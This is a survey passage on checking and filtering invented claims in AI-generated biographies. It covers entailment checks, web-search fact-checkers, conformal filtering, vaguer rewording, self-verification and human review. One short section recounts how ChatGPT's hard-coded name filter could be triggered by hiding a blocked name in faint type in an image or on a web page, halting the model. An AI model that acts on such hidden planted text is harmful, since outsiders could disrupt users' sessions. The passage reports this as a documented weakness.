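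Fixed rules work best on narrow subjects. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) reports results for a script of hand-written patterns that checks short restaurant descriptions against a list of attributes. The script judged 99.5% of one system's descriptions correctly, but only 88.5% of those written by people. It flagged every human-written description that contained an error, but 22% of its flags were false alarms, because people used wordings that its developers had not expected. It also missed additions outside its list, such as "with full service". Dušek and Kasner consider such scripts practical only in limited domains, and descriptions of people can involve many more attributes than descriptions of restaurants.

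Enforcing a strict format can also mean discarding much of what a model writes. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models*, had Claude 2 write paragraphs for a chemistry review in a fixed format, with a DOI (a publication's unique identifier) for each source. Their program rejected paragraphs that broke the format or cited a DOI that was not on the list of supplied articles. Of 875 attempts, 36% passed, so the model wrote nearly three paragraphs for each one the program kept. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected paragraphs contained a false claim, so the pass rate doesn't measure accuracy.

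### Blocking a name altogether

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, delete it and show an error message. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.

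The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) compares this to an old-fashioned IF-THEN instruction. If the name appears, the program deletes the text and prints an error. OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it removed the block on David Mayer. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names. The first blocked name was probably Hood's, which ChatGPT already would not output in mid-2023, after he had threatened to sue. Turley had also complained publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented.

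The filter blocked every false claim about Hood within ChatGPT, but it also blocked every true one, including that he had exposed wrongdoing. It did nothing for people whose names were not on the list. It also didn't apply to OpenAI's programming interface, so a company that built a profile generator on the same models could still have received and published the false claim that Hood had been convicted.

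The rule did not distinguish between people with the same name, so it affected all of them. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer. They would have had trouble using ChatGPT for anything that included their own name, and a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used it to sort a class list. These examples are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have counted how many people the filter affected.

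The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could have stopped ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

After the fix, Entrepreneur found that ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying the name could refer to several people and asking for more context, which is a much better way to handle a shared name. The other five names still produced an error.

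### Does the record entail the claim?

Entailment software can handle much of the rewording that fixed rules can't, because it doesn't depend on matching words. It should recognise that someone who works in Leeds works in Yorkshire, and that a record without awards does not entail "award-winning". To check "a decade ago", it would also need the current date in the record.

Dušek and Kasner's study is an early example of this method for text written from structured data. They turned each field into a sentence with a simple template, then used an entailment model to check whether the generated text entailed each fact, to find omissions, and whether all the facts together entailed the text, to find additions. One record stated that Blue Spice was a pub in the riverside area. The generated text was "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of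 0.04 that this text entails that Blue Spice is a pub, and 0.11 that the record entails the text. The program therefore reported both an omission and an addition.

On the restaurant descriptions, this check was less accurate than the hand-written script. It was correct on 97.8% of the machine-written texts, compared with the script's 99.5%, and on 70.0% of the human-written ones, compared with 88.5%. Some of its mistakes involved rewording, such as rejecting "cheap" for a restaurant with prices under £20. But it needs much less work for each new subject.

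When the researchers replaced the custom templates with one generic template ("The [attribute] of [subject] is [value]"), accuracy on the machine-written texts fell to 83.3%, and only 36% of the flags were correct. An editor who tries this should therefore turn Marchbank's fields into natural sentences, such as "Tove Marchbank started working for the firm in 2016", rather than "The start year of Tove Marchbank is 2016".

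The check for additions gives one verdict on the whole text, so it can't show the editor which of Marchbank's ten claims to remove. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a current program, HallDetect, that checks claims separately:

1. A small language model extracts up to ten claims from the text. Its instructions are to copy them exactly, even if they seem wrong, so that it does not quietly correct them.
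2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages.
3. An entailment model compares each claim with every passage. The program keeps the highest probability of entailment and, separately, the highest probability of contradiction.
4. It combines the results into one score for the text.

The formulas are:

score of a claim = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

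score of the text = 1 − (product of the n claim scores)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the text gets the worst possible score, 1. The program flags texts that score 0.5 or more.

The researchers' example uses illustrative probabilities and takes a news story as its source. In the story, a city council approves a $4.2 million extension to a light-rail line, the mayor praises the plan, and a council member votes against it.

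| Claim in the summary | Highest P(entailment) | Highest P(contradiction) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The program flags the summary and shows the passage each verdict is based on, so a reviewer can quickly see that the source contradicts the claim about the mayor and never mentions parking.

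The third row matters most for descriptions of people, because most invented attributes add something that the record doesn't mention. Such a claim should get low probabilities for both entailment and contradiction, so its score will be close to zero and could be positive or negative. Suppose a profile contains an invented conviction and nine claims that each score 0.96. If the conviction scores −0.01, the text scores 1 and the program flags it. If the conviction scores 0.01, the text scores 0.39 and passes. An editor would do better to check each claim's score and remove any claim that the record does not clearly entail.

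The limit of ten claims is another problem. It is just enough for Marchbank's profile, but it would leave most of the claims in a typical FActScore biography unchecked.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three small models for extracting claims. The table shows the range of results, counted per text rather than per claim.

| Test material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
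| News summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 |
| News summaries with planted errors | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 |

HallDetect finds nearly all the faulty texts but also flags many good ones. On dialogue summaries, almost four in five flags were false alarms. When the same entailment model compared whole news summaries with whole articles, its precision was 0.83 but its recall was only 0.52. The researchers prefer high recall because missing an error in an audit is worse than raising a false alarm, and the same is probably true when the error is an invented criminal conviction.

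It's unclear how much of the improvement in recall came from splitting the summary and how much from splitting the source. The older experiments in *SummaC* suggest that the benefit of splitting depends on the entailment model. With one model, comparing single sentences instead of whole texts raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 70%. With a model trained on more data, accuracy was 72% either way.

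HallDetect did better than the simple alternatives on three of the four tests, but Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model they consider its closest competitor. They ran each test once, with language models from 2024, and none of the tests was about profiles. The whole system runs on one consumer graphics card, so an employer could check staff profiles without sending personal records to another company.

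### Checking by search

When a model writes a description from memory, there is no record to compare it against, so the checking program has to find evidence itself. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by searching Google. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with its title. It discards claims irrelevant to the request. For each remaining claim, it writes five search queries, reads short extracts from the top three results of each, and decides whether they support the claim.

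Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore's software and with their own program, BAFE. BAFE first looks for support for each claim on a Wikipedia page. If it finds none, it runs a single Google search. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from 18 biographies, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

| Program | Agreement with people | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
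|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's software does poorly here partly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. It rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography, does not include this fact. All three judges agreed on 87% of the claims, so there was little room to do better than BAFE, though BAFE's developers also designed the comparison.

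SAFE's errors show that more searching does not always help. It rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the short extracts from Google did not describe them, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page do. For the film *City of God*, the extracts repeated the phrase "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to "Academy Awards". Such repetition adds no new evidence but can make a misreading more likely. SAFE counted these as 50 Oscar nominations and rejected the correct number, four.

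Later systems work in much the same way. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several, including VeriScore, which extracts only claims that a search could verify, and VeriFastScore, which trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. They all depend on extraction, since a program can't check a claim it failed to extract. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that SAFE's rewriting can change the meaning of a claim, and that extracting all the claims from a text at once tends to omit important ones. A phrase as short as "award-winning" seems especially easy to miss.

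Shorter texts take less work to check because they contain fewer claims to search for, and they also tend to be more accurate. According to BAFE, 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies had support, compared with about 90.5% in its 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When they put a false birth date in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, so early mistakes may matter less than Min and colleagues suggested.

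### When the web doesn't describe the right person

These agreement rates are for people with Wikipedia pages. A search for Marchbank might find nothing, and because BAFE counts a claim as a factual error if it finds no support, it would then reject her job and employer along with the invented award. An editor who saw ten rejected claims would learn only that the search found nothing about her. A third label for claims the program couldn't settle, like the "unsure" option in OpenAI's biography test, would at least separate missing evidence from contrary evidence.

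If Marchbank shares her name with somebody better known, the search may find the wrong person. Chiang and Lee propose checking all the claims in a biography against one person's page, which requires the program to work out which pages belong to whom. This is easy on Wikipedia, where each person has a separate page. For a doctoral student who isn't on Wikipedia, they suggest checking whether a LinkedIn profile and a list of publications link to the same personal homepage. They have not tested this, and they expect it to be difficult when pages contain too little identifying information.

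Even though Wikipedia gives people separate pages, the automatic version of the check was too lenient. It gave one Llama 2 model's biographies an average score of 86.4%, while human annotators gave the same biographies 78.4%. Human investigators also confuse people who share a name. The blocked name David Mayer may have referred to a historian whom official agencies had confused with a Chechen terrorist who used his name as an alias. A search-based check could easily repeat this error, because some of the pages it found would connect the name with terrorism.

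Finally, a web page about the right person may be wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that checking a claim against a source measures whether the two agree, not whether the claim is true. There seems to be little research on how often this affects searches about private people, but the Wall Street Journal gives one example. An online article quoted Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor who studies data protection, on whether an AI avatar could replace the late actor Robbie Coltrane. Binns had never said the quoted words, and the website was full of AI-generated text. A program that searched for evidence of the quotation could have found that article and accepted the quotation as real. Similarly, if Marchbank's employer published the original profile, a later search for her university would find the University of Sheffield on the firm's own website.

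## How should a system decide which claims to keep?

The checks described so far give each claim a score, such as the share of repeated answers that agree with it or the probability that a record entails it. Somebody still has to decide what happens to a claim that scores 0.6. If the claim is that Tove Marchbank studied at the University of Sheffield, a program can keep it, make it less specific ("she studied at a university"), mark it as uncertain ("she may have studied at the University of Sheffield"), delete it, send it to a person for review, or withhold the whole profile.

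*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) compares several of these options. Its default cut-offs are 0.78 for a detailed claim and 0.58 for a vaguer version of it. Developers can set such numbers by hand, but small changes can greatly alter the text.

### Ten claims and two cut-offs

Suppose a program gives the ten claims in Marchbank's original profile these made-up confidence scores and deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

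| Claim | Score | True? | In the record? | Kept at 0.5? | Kept at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge inspector | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works for Harrow & Pell | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works in Leeds | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree in civil engineering | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| University of Sheffield | 0.74 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Married | 0.72 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
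| Started in 2016 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two daughters | 0.55 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Northern Bridges Award | 0.41 | No | No | No | No |
| Award dates from 2021 | 0.22 | No | No | No | No |

The next table counts the results, first by truth and then by support in the record.

| Action | Claims kept | False claims left | True claims lost | Unsupported claims left | Supported claims lost |
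|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Withhold the profile | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 removes the last two false claims, but also two true ones. Any cut-off that removes the false claim about Sheffield also removes Marchbank's marriage and start year, because they score lower. Only better scores would prevent this. These scores also don't measure support in the record, so even the 0.8 cut-off keeps a degree that the record doesn't mention and drops a start year that the record includes.

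A cut-off of 0.9 limits the risk of error for each claim to 10% only if the scores are real probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the claims that score 0.9 are true. The right cut-off also depends on how bad an error is, as with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong guesses. Claims about convictions need a much stricter cut-off than claims about prizes, because an invented conviction does more harm.

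### Setting the cut-off from labelled examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning unreliable scores into a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to text. The user chooses a probability, such as 80%, and the method finds a cut-off that leaves a text free of errors with at least that probability:

1. Collect n requests like those the system will receive, and have the model answer them.
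2. Split each answer into claims, score every claim, and have people label it right or wrong.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its wrong claims. For Marchbank's profile, this is just above 0.74, the score of the claim about Sheffield.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the chance of error that the user accepts.
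5. In each new text, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off, and have a model join the rest into prose.

Suppose that nine labelled biographies need cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.93. For a probability of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the program uses the eighth-lowest cut-off, 0.81. If a tenth biography is of the same kind, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so there is an 80% chance that 0.81 is strict enough for it. For a probability of 95%, 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to a k of 10. With only nine examples, the program would have to delete every claim.

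A single error makes a text fail, which is a demanding standard. If a biography has 50 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the biography has only an 8% chance of being free of errors. To raise that to 80%, each claim would need a 99.6% chance of being right.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 50 people from the FActScore data. Each claim's score depended on how many of five further samples supported it. The researchers themselves checked the claims with Google, counting unverifiable claims as wrong and subjective ones as right. Without filtering, 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of errors. The filter raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

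### An average, not a promise to each person

The 80% is an average over people like those in the labelled examples. If two-thirds of requests concern famous people and the filtered text is free of errors for 95% of them, the system meets its target even if the text is free of errors for only 50% of everyone else. If the cut-off was set using only people with Wikipedia pages, the guarantee doesn't cover people without one, such as a little-known bridge inspector.

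The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled examples that a developer might have collected. Across random splits of Mohri and Hashimoto's small dataset, the success rate varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the model adds nothing when it joins the remaining claims. Under this guarantee, an empty text counts as free of errors.

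In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia and used software to label the claims. When they used one cut-off for everybody, the success rate varied with how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page, and it was substantially lower for people about whom the model had probably seen little text.

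Their solution is to vary the cut-off with the number of page views. This made the success rate roughly equal at every level of popularity, but the filter then kept fewer claims about little-known people and more about famous ones. The method can give a guarantee for each group that a developer defines in advance, but an exact guarantee for each individual would require strong assumptions about the data. Only 1.5% of the people in the sample had fewer than 100 page views in the month measured, and Marchbank has no page.

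For these biographies, Cherian and colleagues counted a text as a success if it had at most three false claims. They chose this looser standard because the scores didn't separate true claims from false ones well. When they required no false claims and tried to keep most of the text, they could seldom guarantee a success rate above 50%. This is consistent with the earlier 80%, which required removing about half the claims and came from a stronger model. But a text that meets the looser standard could still seriously harm the person it describes, for example by falsely saying they were convicted of fraud.

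The same team also reversed the procedure, so that a developer chooses how much text to keep and the program reports the probability that the result meets the standard. For medical questions, keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers gave probabilities between 50% and 85%. Reporting this probability is more honest than making a fixed promise and leaving nothing to read, but the reader must then decide what to do with a text that has a 55% chance of being free of errors.

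Better scores let a system keep more claims at the same target. On the medical questions, with a fixed target of 90%, Cherian and colleagues kept 39% of the claims by combining four scores, compared with 24% using one score. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, however poor, so it does not determine how many claims survive. Even random scores would satisfy it, by deleting nearly everything. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise finds that filtering depends critically on the scores when a model writes from retrieved documents. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead predicts a separate cut-off for each request from its wording.

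Web search doesn't remove the trade-off either. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers systems that search in several rounds, notes that a stricter target can leave fewer claims or an empty response. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports that, for agents that decide what to search for, fewer answers contained any claims as the target became stricter, but more of the remaining answers had full support.

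### True sentences that mislead

Filtering with a target of 80% can remove most or all of a biography, as it did in two examples that Mohri and Hashimoto published. For Luis Guillermo Rivera, a high jumper, the filter removed every claim, and the program displayed a message suggesting a search engine. For Zelma Wilson, it left only the statement that she was an American architect.

The biography of John Estes has a more serious problem. GPT-4's original answer listed four people with that name and included a note that more information was needed to identify the right one. The filter kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes and removed the note. A reader who had asked about a different John Estes would get a short, confident text about the wrong man, which would still count as a success by the filter's standard if each remaining claim was true of the musician.

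In another example, GPT-4 wrote that the para-athlete Sharad Kumar had polio as a child. The filter removed the diagnosis but left the phrase "despite his condition", so the reader has to guess the condition. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), it is enough to judge claims separately in biographies, unlike in mathematical reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. These two examples suggest that this is not always enough.

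Deleting claims could do the most damage in texts about accusations. An accurate biography of Brian Hood might mention that he worked at a company involved in a bribery case and that he reported the bribes. If the second claim scored slightly lower than the first, a filter could delete it and leave a text that implies he was guilty, even though every remaining statement is true. An acquittal could disappear from a biography in the same way. A system could guard against this by keeping or deleting such claims together. Nobody seems to have measured how often filters create false impressions this way.

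### Having the model question its own draft

Instead of cutting claims by score, a program can have the model revise its draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe a method with four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

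In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the revised list left her out. On similar questions, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names.

The model should not see the draft while it answers, because it tends to repeat what it has already written. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

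The table shows the results for biographies by Llama 65B, with FActScore's software as the judge. The last two columns are estimates from the first two.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
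| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported claims and lost very few supported ones. In 2023, this put an open model ahead of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI on the same measure, though PerplexityAI, which could search the web, was still better on very rare facts.

The method has the same weakness as other checks that rely on a model's own answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model without outside information may confirm its own mistakes.

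*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares Chain-of-Verification on five newer models with the paper's own method, which makes doubtful claims vaguer. When the biographies contained the same amount of detail, Chain-of-Verification had an error rate that was on average 16 percentage points higher. The gap was 21 points for GPT-5.2 but less than one point for gpt-oss-120b.

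### Saying less instead of nothing

Goren and colleagues propose a method that splits a text into claims and has the model give each one a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim below the cut-off, the model writes increasingly vague versions, each of which follows from the one before. A date might go from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920" and "the 1920s". The program picks the most specific version that passes the cut-off and deletes the claim if none does. The model then turns the selected claims back into prose.

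For Marchbank's university, the series might be "the University of Sheffield", "a university in Yorkshire", "a university in England" and "a university". The first two are false because she studied at Newcastle, but the last two are true. For her award, even "she won an award" is false, because she never won anything. Vaguer wording can therefore correct a wrong detail but not a wholly invented event. It can also make an accusation worse, since "she has a criminal record" also covers crimes more serious than fraud.

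To measure how much detail survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how many people a claim could describe:

information in a claim = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) ÷ log(all people)

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Rarer details score higher whether or not a reader needs them.

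For all five models tested on 183 biographies, making claims vaguer gave a better balance between errors and detail than deleting them. Each method's score is its error rate added up over the range of detail kept, so lower is better. GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 with deletion and 7.5 with vaguer claims, an improvement of 36%. The average improvement was 21%.

In an extreme case, 70% of the claims in gpt-oss-20b's unedited biography of the film director George Cukor failed the fact-check. A cut-off of 75 reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A cut-off of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, leaving a biography that ends with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

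Readers may prefer a few errors to vaguer wording, but in a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, the majority of three GPT-5.6 Sol runs judged the vaguer text more useful 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, the original won 12 times and the vaguer text only three. Its originals often contained no more errors than the edited versions, so the editing removed detail for little benefit. The comparison included only 20 pairs for each model, but it suggests that vaguer wording is most useful for models that make many mistakes. The editing also increased the average time per biography for gpt-oss-120b from 109 to 281 seconds on one graphics processor.

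Making claims vaguer rarely made other claims hard to understand. In ten biographies, the team found 114 claims that depended on another claim for context, and only four of them became unclear at any cut-off. The test was for missing context, so it might not detect that an acquittal had been left out.

Goren and colleagues also use labelled examples to set their cut-off, but they aim for a given share of false claims, which is a weaker standard than aiming for none. GPT-5.2's biographies averaged 50 claims, so a target of 5% would still leave two or three false claims in a typical biography if all 50 were kept in some form.

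The remaining option is to mark a claim as uncertain. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) connects this with vaguer wording by instructing a model to make a claim less specific until the model "would guess", is "somewhat confident" or is "confident" that it is true. The resulting statement doesn't need a "probably". A hedge such as "Marchbank may have studied at the University of Sheffield" leaves the false detail in the text, and the next person to summarize the profile can drop the "may". This risk is minor for a university, but a program should delete "she may have been convicted of fraud" unless it has evidence for the conviction.

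## How much does human review catch?

A program can send a doubtful claim to a person instead of deleting or softening it. How much that person catches depends on what they can compare the claim with. If the web editor has Tove Marchbank's record open, she can see that it has no field for a university and strike out the mention of the University of Sheffield in a few seconds. Without the record, she can't tell whether "born in Leeds" or "born in York" is correct, however carefully she reads the sentence.

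Some reviewers can also rely on memory. A doctor reading a note about a patient she has just treated knows whether she applied a splint. Marchbank could correct her whole profile from memory, as Monperrus did with his biographies, and confirm the degree that her record leaves out. But people rarely get to review what a model writes about them before others read it.

### Do reviewers agree?

Reviewers agree closely when they have the answers in front of them. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked responses from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98.

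Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, gave reviewers a harder task. Medical professionals, students training for medical jobs, and AI researchers marked errors, section by section, in chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had no answer key, though the students and researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 (like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). They usually agreed that a section was fine, but all the reviewers reported an error in only six of 1,741 sections.

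GPT-5 then searched the same answers for errors. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to medical experts and, separately, to fact-checkers. The reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all of these sections. The table compares each group's verdicts with those of the medical experts.

| | Both found an error | Only the medical expert did | Only the other did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
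| First reviewers | 14.0% | 70.3% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 20.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Fact-checkers | 66.4% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

The average first reviewer found about one in six of the errors that the medical experts confirmed, and GPT-5 found three in four. This count leaves out errors that nobody suspected, so both shares are probably too high.

The experts' verdicts are not a firm standard either. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance because they found errors in most sections (alpha was 0.05). They also read comments describing the suspected errors, which may have persuaded some of them. An "error" could also be a matter of tone, such as making a symptom sound too urgent. Where someone studied is less open to interpretation than medical advice, so people who check biographies against evidence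 should agree more often, as the FActScore annotators did.

Reviewers miss errors even with the source at hand. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined summaries that people had already labelled for an earlier dataset. A language model suggested further errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as consistent. The total number of errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

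Reviewers also mark things that aren't wrong. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers re-examined 108 error marks that crowdworkers had made in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer texts, but mostly in different places. A second reviewer would therefore find some errors that the first missed, but would also add false alarms.

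### Editing biographies of people who don't exist

Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), in *SynthBio*, had people do something very close to the web editor's job. They wanted a cleaner test set than WikiBio, whose biographies often go beyond their tables. They also wanted fictional subjects, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had memorized. They built the set in four steps:

1. A program chose an occupation, gender, nationality and birth date for each person. A language model filled in the rest of the record, such as parents, degrees, prizes and cause of death.
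2. People edited the records to make them plausible, so that nobody died before being born, for example.
3. A model about the size of GPT-3 wrote three biographies from each record.
4. People compared each biography with its record. They deleted anything the record didn't support, corrected wrong details and added missing ones. If they couldn't fix a biography within two minutes, they could discard it.

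Reviewers spent an average of 154 seconds on each record and 239 seconds on each biography. They discarded 43% of the biographies and edited 97% of those they kept. Counting the time spent on discarded drafts but not on records, each usable biography took about seven minutes to review. The drafts averaged 234 words and the final biographies 112. One reviewer deleted a claim that a person had multiple sclerosis, which nothing in the record supported.

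Separate raters gave the finished biographies an average of 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness to the record, compared with 2.5 for WikiBio. The raters didn't score the unedited drafts, so these scores don't show how much of the difference came from editing.

Some errors remained. Yuan and colleagues printed four sample biographies "after all human edits", and three of them contain mistakes:

- Mari Rami's record gives her year of birth as 1901, but her biography gives 1931. The biography also says where "Maria" is buried, and Maria is Rami's daughter.
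- Tacettin Güntekin's record lists a prize from 1983, eleven years after his death. His biography dates the prize to 1963, which is more plausible but contradicts the record.
- Alvaro Ochoa is non-binary, and the biography switches between "he" and "they".

Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the reviewers had all the information they needed to catch these mistakes, and the researchers proofread the collection afterwards. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent pronouns were a wider problem, although they had told reviewers to correct them. Only one person reviewed each item.

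A current model would make fewer mistakes than this one did, so the review would probably go faster. Reviewers might also be less careful, because someone who has read fifty correct profiles in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

### What gets past both filters and people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited their own review process in *Dual Optimal*, where they built chatbot training data from invented scenarios. The scenarios aren't biographies, but each comes with a model answer that must not distort the scenario's facts. A small language model rejected faulty items, and four graduate students then each accepted or rejected items in a separate batch of the rest. These two stages removed 8.8% of the items. Another student and a different language model then independently audited a random sample of the accepted items.

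| Fault in accepted items | Found by the student | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or contradictory scenario | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Answer distorts the scenario | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Deliberately bad answer not bad in the intended way | 4.9% | 8.8% |

By the student's count, 4.9% to 10.8% of accepted items were still faulty, depending on how often an item had more than one fault. Even if every rejected item was faulty, the two stages would have caught only about half to two-thirds of the faulty items.

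Wang and colleagues trust the student's figures more than the model's. The model reported more faults on every criterion, which they take as a sign that it was oversensitive. But the same pattern would appear if the student had overlooked faults, as Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers did. The true rates could well lie between the two columns.

### Fluent text and trusting readers

A reviewer can tell little from polished writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions from job, dating and hospitality profiles were written by a person or a machine. In the main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped.

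This experiment tested whether people recognize machine authorship, not whether they notice false statements, and it used models that are now old. Participants tended to attribute text about family life to a human writer, although it was no more common in the human profiles in this sample. The mention of two daughters in Marchbank's profile might therefore make the whole text seem more trustworthy. Concrete questions worked somewhat better than general impressions. When other people marked which profiles were repetitive or nonsensical, a simple rule based on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time. Someone reviewing a biography could similarly ask "Which field supports this?" about each claim instead of "Does this look right?"

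*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* studied doctors' edits to AI drafts of discharge notes. In 50 drafts, an audit found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who each edited that draft, five removed the invented treatment and the least experienced left it in. One case isn't enough to establish whether experience made the difference, but a false treatment can remain after a doctor's review. The omissions mattered less, because doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

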